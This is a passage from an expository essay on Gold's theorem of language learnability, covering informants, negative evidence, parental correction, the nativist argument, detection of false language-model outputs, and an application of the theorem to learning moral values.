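L∞ contains every string of L₃, so none of those strings can refute the guess L∞, but the label "out" on aaaaaa refutes it at once. Labels likewise eventually refute every other wrong candidate that comes before the target. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) state in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* that every countable class is identifiable from an informant, though the learners need not be computable.

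Gold's computable learners cannot identify all the recursive languages. A teacher with a copy of the learner can show this by labeling every string, in a fixed order, as in or out of a language. At any point the teacher can label every later string "out", or it can label the next string "in" and every string after that "out". Each continuation describes a finite language, so a learner for all recursive languages must identify both. The two languages differ, so the learner's current guess is wrong for at least one of them, and the learner must eventually change its guess on that continuation. The teacher tries both, a little further each time, until it finds a change, then keeps the labels up to that point and repeats the process. The resulting language is recursive, because the teacher's procedure computes its labels, but the learner never settles on a guess for it.

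The learner's guess then changes infinitely often. The language is recursive, because we can find any string's label by running the teacher until it reaches that string. But we can't say in advance how long the teacher's searches will take, so the language need not be primitive recursive, and the argument is compatible with Gold's positive result.

### Why labels remove the difficulty

We can represent a language as a set of labelled pairs, one for each string over the alphabet. The set for L₃ includes (aaa, in) and (aaaa, out), and the set for L∞ includes (aaa, in) and (aaaa, in). L₃ is a subset of L∞, but its set of pairs is not a subset of the set for L∞, because the set for L∞ does not contain (aaaa, out).

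If each language is represented as a set of pairs, each containing a string and a label for whether it belongs to the language, no set can be a proper subset of another, because each has exactly one pair for every string. Angluin's condition requires each set to have a finite subset, called a tell-tale, that none of its proper subsets in the class contains. There are no such proper subsets here, so even the empty set is a tell-tale.

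An informant for a language is a text for the set of pairs in which each string comes with a label for whether it is in the language. Positive examples are therefore as good as an informant if they carry the labels themselves. For example, "'Kicked Mary the boy' is not English" is a correct English sentence that labels another string as outside the language. A text that contained such a sentence for every string outside the language would give the learner all the information an informant does.

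Negative examples are not enough by themselves to escape Gold's proof. In Johnson's summary of Gold, an informant must present every sentence of the target at least once, but need not present every string outside it. This condition is too weak because, for the class containing L∞ and L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, a teacher could label b, bb, bbb and so on as outside the target, but never label any string of a's that way. The learner would receive infinitely many negative examples, none of them useful, and Gold's proof would still apply.

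To rule out each candidate that properly contains the target, the learner needs at least one string from that candidate labeled "out". A single label can rule out many candidates. If the target is L₃, the label "out" on aaaa rules out L₄, L₅, L₆ and so on, as well as L∞.

### Treating absence as evidence

A learner without labels might infer that a string is outside the language because it has never appeared, which is called indirect negative evidence. Prinz proposed that children predict what adults will say and treat a failed prediction as evidence against the rule behind it, which would give them "a rich source of negative data without ever being corrected". Cowie also appealed to indirect negative evidence.

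Johnson replies that Gold's theorem covers every learner, including those that use absence in this way. One example is the patient learner discussed with the proof, which gives up L∞ after a few repeats. Johnson accepts that a child who has adopted too large a language could use indirect negative evidence to retreat to a smaller one. But he says that learning a class that contains an ascending chain and its union requires something more, such as explicit labels.

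Scholz raises a different objection, against MacWhinney's proposal that a child may infer that a construction is ungrammatical because it never hears it. A child who reasoned this way and had never heard "wombat" and "soliloquy" in the same clause would wrongly conclude that grammar forbids the combination. The sentences a child hears always leave out indefinitely many grammatical combinations, so the child would go from one wrong grammar to another forever.

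Her objection is correct for a learner that treats every absence alike and has an infinite target. Prinz's child can do better, because it compares what it hears with what it expected to hear. Suppose "wombat" and "soliloquy" each occur in one sentence in 100,000, independently of each other. They would occur together in one sentence in ten billion. Among the 4,280,000 sentences that Morgan estimated a child hears, the expected number of such sentences is about 0.0004, so their absence is almost no evidence that the language excludes them. But a child should hear a grammatical construction that normally occurs in one sentence in 10,000 about 428 times, so its absence is strong evidence that the language excludes it.

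This inference depends on what the learner may assume about frequency and order. It works if there is a limit to how long the teacher can delay a string, or if the learner knows the probabilities that go with each grammar, as Horning's learner does. If a grammatical string may be arbitrarily rare, no absence is long enough to justify excluding it. Johnson's reply and Prinz's proposal are therefore compatible, because Johnson is right about arbitrary texts and Prinz may be right about the texts children receive.

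Scholz also accuses MacWhinney of inconsistency, because he avoids Gold's negative theorem by denying that its assumptions fit children, but then relies on Gold's positive theorem about informants, which has the same assumptions apart from the labels. He also hasn't shown that children infer a complete list of the strings outside their language. But a defender of indirect negative evidence doesn't need the informant theorem, because they can drop the assumption that examples come in an arbitrary order and rely on results about probabilities, which Scholz places outside Gold's model.

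### Do parents correct children's grammar?

If parents corrected every mistake, a child's experience would be closer to learning from an informant. Whether they do is an empirical question that Gold's proof leaves open. Researchers often cite a 1970 study by Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon on this question, but it appeared three years after Gold's paper, so his theorem cannot rest on it.

Many researchers hold that children do not use negative evidence, and Johnson cites Gary Marcus (1993) for this view. Others point to less direct forms of correction. Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark, for example, argued in 2003 that adults give children negative evidence when they restate a child's mistaken sentence correctly.

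An earlier exchange shows what is at stake for Gold's model. In 1988, Bohannon and Stanowicz reported how adults respond to two-year-olds. Gordon (1990), in *Learnability and Feedback*, gives their main figures:

- Adults followed about 34% of the children's syntactic errors with implicit feedback, such as a recast (a corrected version of the sentence) or an expansion.
- 70% of the recasts and expansions came after ungrammatical sentences, so 30% came after grammatical ones.
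- 90% of exact repetitions came after grammatical sentences.

Bohannon and Stanowicz argued that such feedback is in some sense equivalent to negative evidence and undermines the case for innate knowledge. Gordon replies that it falls far short of an informant. Most errors receive no response, and a child who took every recast as a sign of error would wrongly reject some correct sentences. In Gold's model, this child would do worse than a child with no feedback, who can at least identify the finite languages.

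Gordon's conclusion applies to a child who treats each recast as a definite label, but a child could also treat recasts as uncertain evidence. If half of a child's sentences were ungrammatical, one recast would favour "ungrammatical" by 7 to 3 on the reported figures. If adults recast five out of five sentences of the same type, and their responses were independent, the odds would be about 69 to 1. Gordon accepts that children might learn from inconsistent feedback in roughly this way if they can apply it to types of sentence, but he points out that a child must already have some sort of grammar to recognise that two sentences are of the same type. Indirect negative evidence has the same difficulty, since the child in Prinz's account has to notice that a type of sentence is missing.

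Gordon also describes children who learn with little or no correction. Some children whose parents speak a pidgin, a makeshift language with almost no syntax, develop a creole with a full syntax. Their parents can't correct them because the parents don't know the creole. In Trackton, a rural community in the Carolinas that Shirley Brice Heath studied, adults rarely spoke to young children except to give orders or reprimands. Gordon calls these studies somewhat informal. They suggest that children can do without regular correction, but they don't show that correction is useless to children who receive it.

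### Detecting false outputs

Karbasi and colleagues ask whether an algorithm can detect that a language model produces false statements. In their setup, the target K is the set of true statements, and G is the set of statements the language model can produce. The detector sees a text for K and can test whether a given string belongs to G or to a given candidate language. It succeeds if, from some step on, it always correctly decides whether G contains anything outside K.

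For a countable class of languages, detecting whether a set G contains strings outside the target language K is exactly as hard as identifying K from text. One direction of the proof is simple. If a learner identifies K, then at step t the detector checks the first t strings over the alphabet and reports an error if any of them is in G but not in the learner's current guess. Once the guess is right, the detector raises no false alarms, and it eventually reaches any string in G that is outside K.

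For the other direction, suppose we have a detector and want to identify K. We give the detector each candidate on the list in turn as if it were a language model's output. At each step we guess the first candidate that contains every string seen so far and that the detector currently classifies as free of errors. If a candidate lacks a string of K, that string eventually appears in the text and rules the candidate out. If a candidate properly contains K, no string in the text can rule it out, but the detector eventually reports that it includes strings outside K.

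For example, take the class containing L∞ and every Lₙ, and suppose the model can produce every run of a's. Its outputs are all correct if the target is L∞, but some are wrong if the target is one of the Lₙ. The detector must therefore distinguish L∞ from every Lₙ, which Gold's proof shows is impossible. Detection is possible for the class whose languages are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, since every language in it has a tell-tale. The detector can compute the greatest common divisor of the examples and check whether it divides the model's outputs.

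Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for every countable class when the examples are labelled. Their method reports an error as soon as some string labelled "out" belongs to G, and reports no errors until then. If G contains a string outside K, the informant eventually labels it "out". The method doesn't use the list of candidates, so it works for any target. A report of an error is final, but the next label can always overturn a report of no errors.

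### How far the result supports human feedback

Karbasi and colleagues say that their results support training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and training makes the preferred kinds more likely. They call expert feedback "fundamentally necessary" for detection. The connection is sound in one respect, because the most useful labels for a detector are those on false statements that the model actually produces, and people who judge the model's outputs supply such labels.

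But labels are necessary only under the theorem's conditions, which require a detector to succeed for every target in an unidentifiable class and on every text. A detector without labels may still be right most of the time. Karbasi and colleagues mention SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that uses no labels. It samples several answers from a model and checks them for contradictions, on the idea that accurate answers tend to agree. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm shows that a generator can also avoid errors in the limit without labels. Labels can help a generator avoid errors while also covering much of the target.

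The positive result assumes that every string eventually receives a correct label. In practice, people judge only a limited sample. If one in 1,000 of a model's outputs is false, a random sample of 3,000 outputs contains no false one about 5% of the time. Such a sample can show that false outputs are rare, but it can't show that there are none, as Karbasi and colleagues' definition requires. They suggest studying the looser goal of detecting whether the share of false outputs exceeds some threshold.

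Mistaken labels are another problem. If a person marks one true output as false, Karbasi and colleagues' method reports an error from then on, even if the model never produces a false statement. They leave the question of unreliable labels open.

Their model also has no prompts, treats every statement as either true or false, and gives the detector unlimited time and computing power. They argue that these simplifications strengthen the negative result, because a task that is impossible under such easy conditions should be at least as hard in practice. The same simplifications weaken the positive result, because a task that is possible under easy conditions may not be possible in practice. The theorem gives a reason to collect labels, but it doesn't show how many are enough or whether training on them will make a model reliable.

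### Pairs with hidden labels

People who give feedback on language models often choose the better of two answers without labelling either as right or wrong, so both may be false. Li and colleagues study a different kind of incomplete label. At each step the learner sees two strings and knows that exactly one belongs to the target language, but not which. Every string in the target language must appear in some pair.

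Each pair contains a negative example, but the learner can do less with such pairs than with a text. Suppose the two candidates are the set of all runs of a's and the set of all runs of b's. One string from a text is enough to identify the target. But the teacher can show the pairs {a, b}, {aa, bb}, {aaa, bbb} and so on, which fit both candidates, so the learner can't identify the target. It can't even generate strings from the target, because no string belongs to both languages.

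Li and colleagues prove that a class is identifiable from error-free pairs if and only if it meets two conditions. Every language must have a tell-tale, and any two languages where neither contains the other must share at least one string and together include every string. Pairs therefore never make an unlearnable class learnable. For example, in the class of L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on with L∞, the teacher can pair every run of a's with the string b, so the negative examples don't help the learner.

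The comparison changes if the data contain errors. Consider the sets that contain every positive whole number except one. If a text may include a single wrong number, the teacher can show every number, and this sequence is a possible text for every language in the class. With pairs, the missing number is the only negative example there is, so every correct pair must include it. Suppose 4 is missing and one of the five pairs is wrong:

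| Pair shown | Contains 4? |
|---|---|
| {4, 1} | Yes |
| {4, 2} | Yes |
| {5, 3} | No (wrong pair) |
| {4, 3} | Yes |
| {4, 5} | Yes |

The number 4 is missing from only one pair, while every other number is missing from at least three. A learner that guesses the number missing from the fewest pairs eventually succeeds as long as only finitely many pairs are wrong, even if it doesn't know how many. But Li and colleagues prove that if the number of wrong pairs can grow without limit, even extremely slowly, no learner can reliably distinguish any two languages.

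### Asking about particular strings

A learner could also choose which strings to have labelled. Charikar and Pabbaraju introduced a model in which the generator sees a text and, at each step, may ask whether one string of its choice belongs to the target. By asking about every string in turn, it can get the same labels an informant would give, and so identify the target in any countable class.

Mansouri and colleagues study what such questions add to generation. Their generators output an infinite set of strings at each step, and a generator is stable if its set eventually stops changing and contains only strings of the target. Without questions, stable generation can be impossible. One example is Shafer's class, which contains the set of all positive whole numbers and every set made by removing one number from it. As with a locking sequence, some finite sequence of examples would fix a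 stable generator's output, whatever numbers came next. That output is infinite, so it includes a number not yet shown. If the target is the set without that number, the teacher never shows it, and the generator keeps including it.

This difficulty disappears if the generator can ask whether a string belongs to the target language. It can then go through a list of infinite sets, asking about the strings of the current set one by one and moving to the next set when the answer is "no". It settles on the first set that lies inside the target. Mansouri and colleagues prove that a class has a stable generator of this kind exactly when there is a countable list of infinite sets such that every language in the class contains at least one of them. For a countable class, the languages themselves form such a list.

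They also define certifiable generation, in which the generator must at some point be able to guarantee that its current set is correct, meaning that the set lies inside every candidate that fits the examples and answers so far. Some classes that a learner can identify from text do not allow certifiable generation, even with questions. One such class contains the set of all runs of b's and, for each n, the same set with the run of n b's replaced by the run of n a's. A learner can identify the target from text by guessing the set of all runs of b's until a run of a's appears.

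But suppose the target is the set of all runs of b's. After any finite number of examples and answers, the generator can be certain of only finitely many runs, because every other run is missing from some candidate that still fits. The generator can avoid mistakes by asking about each string before producing it, but it can never safely stop asking.

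## The argument from the theorem to innate grammar

Nobody tells a child whether each possible string is grammatical, and a child can't ask about every string, yet almost all children learn to speak. Some linguists, philosophers and psychologists conclude from this and Gold's theorem that children are born with knowledge of grammar, a view called nativism. Empiricists hold instead that children learn a language with the same general abilities they use to learn that dogs like meat.

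Clark and Lappin (2010), in *Computational Learning Theory and Language Acquisition*, quote several versions of the nativist inference. Kenneth Wexler wrote in 1999 that without serious constraints on human grammar "no possible learning mechanism can in fact learn the class of human grammars". The philosopher Robert Matthews argued in 1989 that Gold's result refutes the idea that a procedure could find the grammar of any natural language from a text alone. He thought that empiricists could save the idea only by limiting which languages are possible, and that this would mean giving up empiricism.

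### The argument in five steps

Johnson reconstructs the argument as four premises and a conclusion:

1. If there are no constraints on language acquisition, then either children have access to negative examples or natural languages are unlearnable.
2. If there are constraints, they are innate.
3. Children have no access to negative examples.
4. Natural languages are learnable.
5. So there are innate constraints on language acquisition.

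Gold's theorem supports only the first premise. A child without constraints could guess almost any language. The class of these languages contains an ascending chain together with its union, so no learner can identify it from positive examples. The other premises are claims about children and need separate evidence. Parents respond to some mistakes but don't come close to labelling every string, so we can grant that children lack the negative examples an informant would give and test the remaining premises.

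### The logical problem of language acquisition

This argument is easy to confuse with the "logical problem of language acquisition", which Johnson explains with an example. A child learning English might guess a language that contains every English sentence and also sentences that begin with the verb, such as "Kicked Mary the boy". Every English sentence fits this larger language, so no sentence she hears can show that her guess is wrong. Children still end up speaking English, and the problem is to explain how.

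MacWhinney's *A multiple process solution to the logical problem of language acquisition* (2004) uses a simpler case to explain Gold's analysis. A child who has learned to add "-ed" to verbs will say "goed" as well as "went", and no correct sentence shows that "goed" is wrong.

Johnson argues that the two problems are distinct, because some strategies solve the logical problem but don't get around Gold's theorem. One such strategy is to prefer smaller languages. Suppose the only candidates are English and the larger language that also allows verb-first sentences. A child with this preference guesses English and would switch only if she heard a sentence like "Kicked Mary the boy", so she doesn't need any correction.

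In a superfinite class, a child who prefers the smallest language that fits the data never says anything new. She avoids "goed", but she also avoids "walked" until she hears someone else say it. The preference therefore helps only if the class leaves out enough small languages that the smallest one that fits goes beyond the data.

### Gold's own explanations

Gold noticed the conflict between his theorem and children's success, and on pages 453 and 454 of his 1967 paper he suggested three ways to resolve it:

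- The class of possible human languages may be much smaller than the classes in his hierarchy. Even if English is context-sensitive, many context-sensitive languages may be impossible as human languages.
- Children may receive negative examples in some form that observers don't recognise as correction.
- There may be restrictions on the texts that children hear, for example on the order of the sentences.

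The nativist argument develops only the suggestion about a smaller class. Restricted texts would also make learning possible, and Pinker (1979) describes one way in *Formal models of language learning*, crediting it to Jerome Feldman. Suppose that all sentences up to a given length appear by a certain time, and that the learner can work out what that time is. If every string of up to three symbols in the language appears within the first 1,000 examples, a learner who has not seen aaa by then knows that it is outside the language, just as if the string had been labeled that way.

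Pinker doubts that children could use this method, because parents never finish with the short sentences before moving on to longer ones. He also reports that attempts to find a helpful order in parents' speech had been disappointing. In *On Learnability* (1979), Levelt says a 1977 study of mothers' speech persuaded him that a theory of acquisition need not assume children hear a carefully ordered series of sentences. He had earlier considered models that did assume this. These findings don't rule out that children get help from the frequencies of sentences, as Horning's learner does.

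### Is the class of human languages superfinite?

Human languages do not appear to be finite. Pinker points out that a speaker of English can always make a new sentence by putting "he insists that" in front of an old one. If no possible human language is finite, the class of human languages is not superfinite, and Gold's own version of the theorem does not apply to it.

Johnson's more general version might still apply. Take a simplified English in which speakers can join any number of sentences with "and". Let E₁ be the version that allows "he insists that" at most once in a row, E₂ the version that allows it at most twice in a row, and so on. Each of these languages is infinite and contains the one before it, and the version with no limit is their union. If all of them, including the unlimited version, were possible human languages, no learner could identify every one of them from positive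 examples. It is plausible that no human language allows seventeen repetitions and forbids an eighteenth, but this is a claim about people, and the theorem can't establish it.

The opening premise also assumes that a child who can guess any language must be able to learn any language. Clark and Lappin object that a learner can often guess many more languages than it can reliably learn. For example, the patient learner from the proof of Gold's theorem sometimes guesses L∞, but it identifies only the finite languages on every text. Similarly, a child might be able to guess any language and still reliably learn every human language, if the human languages form a learnable class. Gold's theorem implies only that this child would fail to learn some other languages. Pinker makes a similar point about children whose guesses favour human languages, and says it would not be surprising if they couldn't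 learn "gerrymandered or exotic" ones.

Clark and Lappin give the substitutable languages, which Clark and Eyraud defined in 2007, as an example of a learnable class that is neither superfinite nor a level of Gold's hierarchy. In a substitutable language, if two expressions can replace each other in one sentence, they can replace each other in every sentence. A learner who hears "The dog barks", "The cat barks" and "I fed the dog" can infer "I fed the cat".

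The runs of a's show how this rule avoids Gold's proof. Suppose a substitutable language contains both a and aa. Each is a complete string, so they can replace each other everywhere. Replacing the last a of aa with aa gives aaa, doing the same to aaa gives aaaa, and so on, so the language must contain every run of a's. The class therefore includes L₁ and L∞ but none of L₂, L₃, L₄ and so on, and it lacks the chain that Gold's proof uses. After seeing only a and aa, the learner can guess L∞ and never have to switch to a smaller set of runs.

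Clark and Eyraud's algorithm identifies the substitutable languages from positive examples. The number of examples and the computing time it needs grow only moderately (polynomially). Some of these languages have relative clauses and yes-or-no questions. But English is not substitutable, because "asleep" and "a doctor" can both follow "She is", while only "a doctor" can follow "She met". The class is therefore only an example of how a simple restriction can make languages learnable from positive examples.

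### A finite number of grammars

Some linguists have proposed a much stronger restriction. In the principles-and-parameters approach, all human languages share the same basic principles and differ only in the settings of a limited number of switches, called parameters. One parameter determines whether speakers may leave out the subject of a sentence, as they can in Spanish. Thirty parameters with two settings each would allow 2³⁰ grammars, or just over a billion.

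A finite class like this is always identifiable from text, as we saw when discussing tell-tales. Clark and Lappin describe a simple learner that lists each language before any larger one that contains it and always guesses the first language on the list that fits the sentences seen so far.

The principles-and-parameters approach escapes Gold's theorem because there are only finitely many parameter settings. Scholz gives a different reason, that children do not test parameters as hypotheses. But Gold's learner can be any rule that turns strings into guesses. A child who sets parameters after hearing sentences follows such a rule, and the settings at any moment are the child's guess.

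Levelt raised a different objection, in a reply to Noam Chomsky, the linguist most closely associated with nativism. Chomsky had suggested that people might be born with exactly 83 possible grammars, and that a child might easily choose among them even if none of the 83 languages had a tester. Levelt considered two such grammars whose languages overlap. To reject one of them, the child has to discover that it does not produce some sentence, but without a tester the child may never find this out.

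Levelt's objection assumes that the child has to check sentences against grammars, but a child born with more information could avoid doing so. Any two of the 83 languages differ on at least one string, and there are 3,403 pairs, so at most 3,403 strings are enough to tell all the languages apart. A child born with a table showing which of these strings belong to which language could keep track of the ones it had heard and look up the language that contains exactly those. Eventually the child would have heard every listed string that belongs to the target language, and the table would give the right answer. The finite class is still learnable, although the child needs a great deal of inborn information.

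The parameters approach doesn't independently support the nativist argument, because it already assumes that people are born with a restricted set of grammars. Learnability also doesn't require a finite class, since the pattern languages and the substitutable languages are infinite classes that can be learned from positive examples.

A finite class can also be too large to search in practice. Pinker calculates that there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ finite-state grammars with seven symbols and seven placeholders. One computer program of the time took several minutes to find a grammar with only two of each, even though it skipped many useless candidates.

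### Does a constraint have to be innate?

Even if children's guesses do have to obey some constraint, Gold's theorem doesn't show where it comes from. It could come from genes, the limits of human memory, general habits of reasoning, or experience before the child heard any sentences. As Johnson notes, innateness does not appear anywhere in Gold's model. Nativists therefore need a separate argument, which is that children need the constraint very early and that it seems too complicated for them to have learned by then.

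Nativists could add that if children learned the constraint from experience, they must already have had some way of learning from that experience. This is true, but empiricists also believe that children are born with general learning abilities. The two sides disagree about whether any inborn abilities are specific to language. The rule behind the substitutable languages, for example, could apply to sequences of musical notes as well as to sentences. Gold's theorem covers both general and language-specific learners, so it can't settle the disagreement.

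Inborn knowledge of grammar can make learning possible only if it rules out enough candidate grammars. In 1965 Chomsky described a type of grammar that Peters and Ritchie later proved could produce every recursively enumerable language. Levelt saw that if children knew in advance only that their language had a grammar of this type, Gold's results would imply that they couldn't learn natural languages even with an informant. He suggested that linguists might have to make their grammars less powerful.

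### Identifiable and acquirable languages

Johnson's main objection to the argument is that "learnable" has two meanings. A class of languages is identifiable if it meets Gold's criterion, and acquirable if children can learn its languages in the ordinary sense. The premise that natural languages are learnable looks like the safest of the four because children learn them all the time, but this shows only that they are acquirable. The two standards differ in four ways.

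| | Identifiable | Acquirable | Which is easier to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | At least one possible rule | Almost any normal child | Identifiable |
| Examples | Every text | Almost any normal environment | Acquirable |
| Time | No limit | Between the ages of one and five | Identifiable |
| Result | Exactly the target | The target or a language similar enough to it | Acquirable |

Neither identifiability nor acquirability implies the other, because each is easier to meet in some respects and harder in others. For example, the class of all finite languages is identifiable but not acquirable, because no child could memorise a language of ten billion unrelated strings.

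A class can also be acquirable without being identifiable. An example is the class that contains L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, together with L∞. Suppose that adults who speak Lₙ, for any n above 1, always say their longest string first, while speakers of L₁ begin with a, a and speakers of L∞ begin with a, aa. A child who used these habits as clues would know the language after two strings. If normal children learned this way, the class would be acquirable, but it is not identifiable, because a text can present the strings in any order.

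The argument for innate grammar works only if "learnable" means the same thing throughout. If it means "acquirable", natural languages are learnable, but Gold's theorem doesn't support the opening premise, because the theorem is about identifiability. If it means "identifiable", the theorem supports the premise, but children's success doesn't show that natural languages are learnable. Children succeed in normal environments, and no one knows whether any learner could succeed on every possible text. For example, no child could learn a language from adults who said the same sentence for twenty years.

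Gold's standard lets the learner take any finite number of examples, whereas a child has limited time. A child who heard the roughly 4.3 million sentences in Morgan's estimate between the ages of one and five would hear about 2,900 a day.

Some philosophers defend Gold's criterion as an idealisation. Johnson attributes the phrase "plausible idealization of the learning situation" to William Demopoulos, and recommends a 1989 paper by Demopoulos and a 1984 paper by Matthews as guides to what the theorem can mean for psychology. Idealising the time limit is reasonable. If no learner can identify a class with unlimited time and computing power, no child can meet the same standard in four years. But Gold's criterion also requires success on every text and an exact match, which makes it harder than the standard children meet. A proof that no learner can satisfy it for some class therefore does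 not show that children would fail to learn that class.

Children may not have an exact target language to learn. Buttery (2018), in *Formal Models of Language*, notes that languages change over time and that some linguists find that adults from similar backgrounds differ in which sentences they judge grammatical.

How much a looser match helps depends on what counts as similar. Pinker reports a result by Wharton that a learner can approximate any primitive recursive language as closely as we like from text alone. This is possible, for example, if every string has a positive weight, the weights add up to 1, and two languages count as similar when the strings on which they differ have a total weight below 1/100. Some finite set of strings then has more than 99/100 of the weight, so the learner only has to list the strings in this set that have appeared. But this learner always ends up with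 a finite list, and a person who knew only a finite list of sentences could not speak English. A definition of acquirability therefore needs a measure of similarity that reflects what speakers can do.

Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that no computer program can produce all the truths of arithmetic without also producing some falsehoods. This limit applies to calculators, but it doesn't affect ordinary calculations, because the truths a calculator can't reach don't come up in them. Johnson thinks Gold's theorem likewise restricts children only in environments that never occur. He doesn't need to prove that every normal environment is free of the problem, because nativists have to show that normal environments cause it, and the theorem implies only that some text does.

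### Sets of sentences and states of mind

Although Chomsky is a nativist, he warned in 1986 against applying this kind of theory to the mind. He was discussing results that Osherson, Stob and Weinstein had based on Gold's model. He objected that these results are about sets of sentences, whereas linguists want to explain the state of mind or brain that enables a person to speak. He also objected that the results ignore sentence structure.

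Johnson replies that the model describes only how a learner's guess depends on the data and leaves open what a guess is. We can treat it as a state of the brain. A learner then guesses a language when the sentences so far have put the learner's brain into the state of someone who speaks that language.

The two earlier grammars for even runs of a's give the string aaaa different structures, [[aa]aa] and [a[aa]a]. A learner who hears plain strings and must find the correct structure has a harder task than one who must find only the correct set of strings. So a class that is unlearnable as a collection of sets of strings is still unlearnable when the learner must also find the structure.

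Johnson adds that the strings in a text could include the brackets, and the theorem would then apply directly to bracketed strings. This is correct, but the theorem shows that the class is unlearnable only if the bracketed languages also include an ascending chain and its union. Extra information can remove such chains, as the colours used by Charikar and colleagues do. Levelt believed that a realistic model of children should pair many of the sentences with information about their structure, and that this information should mainly concern meaning. If children get enough information of this kind, they may not face the problem in Gold's proof.

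Other researchers used learnability theory to test specific constraints. Pinker describes a model by Henry Hamburger, Kenneth Wexler and Peter Culicover that can learn transformational grammars, the type Chomsky introduced. Johnson cites Wexler and Culicover's 1980 book as an example of research that uses constraints based on evidence about language. This approach supports nativism better than a direct appeal to Gold's theorem does, because if researchers can show that a particular constraint makes a realistic class learnable, they can look for evidence that children obey it.

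### What remains of the argument

Some version of the problem arises in every normal environment, even without Gold's theorem. Pinker imagines a learner who has heard only "the dog barks". The language could contain only that sentence, all strings of three words, all strings made of an article, a noun and a verb, all the sentences of English, or that sentence plus every sentence in the *New York Times* of July 4, 1976. Hearing more sentences would rule out some of these, but infinitely many languages would always fit. A child who learns English must therefore favour some of the languages that fit over others.

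By Gold's theorem, no way of favouring some languages over others can succeed for every language and every text. A general-purpose learner who has only positive examples and must find exactly the right language therefore needs some restriction on the possible languages or on the texts. Pinker says that restricting the learner's hypotheses commits us to "at least a weak form of nativism", but this needn't mean inborn knowledge specific to language. He also warns that a restriction may not be enough, because the child must still be able to narrow the remaining languages that fit the data to one as they hear more.

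According to MacWhinney, since about 1980 nativists have relied less on the lack of negative examples and more on the claim that children master some structures without hearing examples of them. Chomsky's best-known example is the question "Is the man who is running coming?" Children form such questions correctly and never say "Is the man who running is coming?" MacWhinney found only one question of this type in about 3 million recorded utterances from conversations with young children. But he found hundreds of questions such as "Where is the dog that you like?", and some such as "Which is the dog that is clawing at the door?" He argues that children can learn the same rule from these.

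## Human values described in the theorem's terms

Some philosophers and psychologists argue that children know more about right and wrong than anyone has taught them, so part of this knowledge must be innate. Nativists make a similar argument about grammar. Gold's theorem is about sets of strings, so we can apply it to morality only if we describe a moral code as a set of strings.

Let each string describe an act and its circumstances, such as "taking an umbrella from the stand, when it is your own". The target is the set of acceptable acts. A grammar is a finite list of principles that determines which acts are in the set, and the class contains every moral code the learner might have to learn. A text lists only acceptable acts, and every acceptable act eventually appears in it. An informant labels every possible act as acceptable or not. If omissions count as acts, the translation also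 covers duties, because an act is a duty when omitting it is unacceptable.

### What the translation leaves out

A set of acceptable acts has only members and non-members, so it can't represent a murder as worse than a petty lie. It also doesn't help someone choose when every available act is outside it, for example when they have made two promises and can keep only one.

The translation also assumes a single, fixed target. Suppose Ann approves of eating meat but not of gambling, and Ben approves of gambling but not of eating meat. A record of everything either of them approves of is a text for a code that allows both, and neither of them holds that code. Moral codes change, too. Old records present duelling as honourable, so a learner that trusted them would be wrong about today's values. Gold's definition of a text excludes such records.

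Real records also differ from texts because people do things they disapprove of, and no one performs every acceptable act. The missing acts need not matter to a learner that only has to act acceptably, since Kleinberg and Wei's generators succeed on incomplete texts.

Some negative results still hold without these simplifications. If a full description of someone's values determines which acts are acceptable, a learner that found the description could also work out the set of acceptable acts. So if no learner can find that set from certain data, none can find the full description from the same data. Richer data could make both tasks easier.

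### A newcomer and a building

Suppose a building has infinitely many numbered rooms. Either all of them are open to visitors, or only rooms 1 to n are, for some n. A newcomer watches where people go.

| What the newcomer learns | Possibilities that remain |
|---|---|
| People enter rooms 1, 2 and 3 | Rooms 1 to n, for any n from 3 up; all rooms |
| People enter rooms 4 and 5 | Rooms 1 to n, for any n from 5 up; all rooms |
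| Someone says that room 9 is closed | Rooms 1 to 5, 1 to 6, 1 to 7 or 1 to 8 |
| People enter room 6 | Rooms 1 to 6, 1 to 7 or 1 to 8 |

The possible rules correspond to the languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, together with L∞, with rooms in place of runs of a's. Watching people enter rooms never shows that a room is closed, so the newcomer can't identify the rule this way. But a single prohibition rules out "all rooms" and leaves finitely many possible rules.

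The newcomer needs much less than an informant here. If any rooms are closed, someone only has to name one of them eventually. The newcomer assumes that all rooms are open until then, and afterwards guesses the smallest range that fits.

One prohibition is enough only because so few rules are possible. Suppose instead that the open rooms could be any finite set, all rooms, or all rooms but one. After hearing that room 9 is closed, the newcomer still has to distinguish "all rooms except 9" from every finite set of rooms without 9. These possibilities again contain an ascending chain and its union, so the newcomer has the same problem as before.

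### Rules with exceptions

Moral rules often have exceptions, and adding exceptions one at a time can produce a chain of codes, each permitting more than the last. Suppose we number the kinds of situation in which someone might want to lie, and the list never ends. One code forbids all lies, the next allows them in the first kind of situation, the next in the first two kinds, and so on. If the class contains all these codes and also the code that allows lies in every listed situation, no learner can identify every one of them from examples of approved conduct alone.

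If a code may either allow everything or forbid exactly one thing, the class of possible codes is unlearnable from text, because it has the same form as Shafer's class of sets with at most one missing number.

A human learner may not have to be ready for all these codes. Nobody seems to hold a code that allows lies only in an arbitrary list of situations. Levine et al. (2024) propose that people often decide whether they may break a rule by imagining how a negotiation about it would turn out. They apply this to written rules in organisations and to unwritten ones such as "don't lie". If exceptions come from a procedure like this, a child doesn't have to learn them one by one, and the class no longer includes codes with arbitrary lists of exceptions. The remaining codes could still form a chain, since the outcome of a negotiation depends on what the people in it want. But applying Gold's theorem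 to values requires showing that the possible codes form a chain with its union, or at least that some of them lack tell-tales.

### Where negative examples come from

Learners of values get more negative examples than learners of grammar. A parent who ignores a child's "goed" will usually object when the child hits someone. In a 2008 paper, Jennifer Wright and Karen Bartsch looked for early moral talk in two children's everyday conversations, but two children are too few to show how much moral instruction children generally receive.

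People also label acts as right or wrong when they write. "He cheated his partner and deserved to be caught" is grammatical, so it is only a positive example for someone learning English, but it labels an act as wrong for someone learning values. A large collection of ordinary text therefore contains many negative examples of conduct, even though it contains few of grammar. These labels sometimes contradict each other, and they cover only acts that somebody thought worth mentioning.

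Developers of AI systems also collect negative examples on purpose when they train a system to avoid answers that people reject. But people often just pick the better of two answers, so a rejected answer may be acceptable and only worse than the other one.

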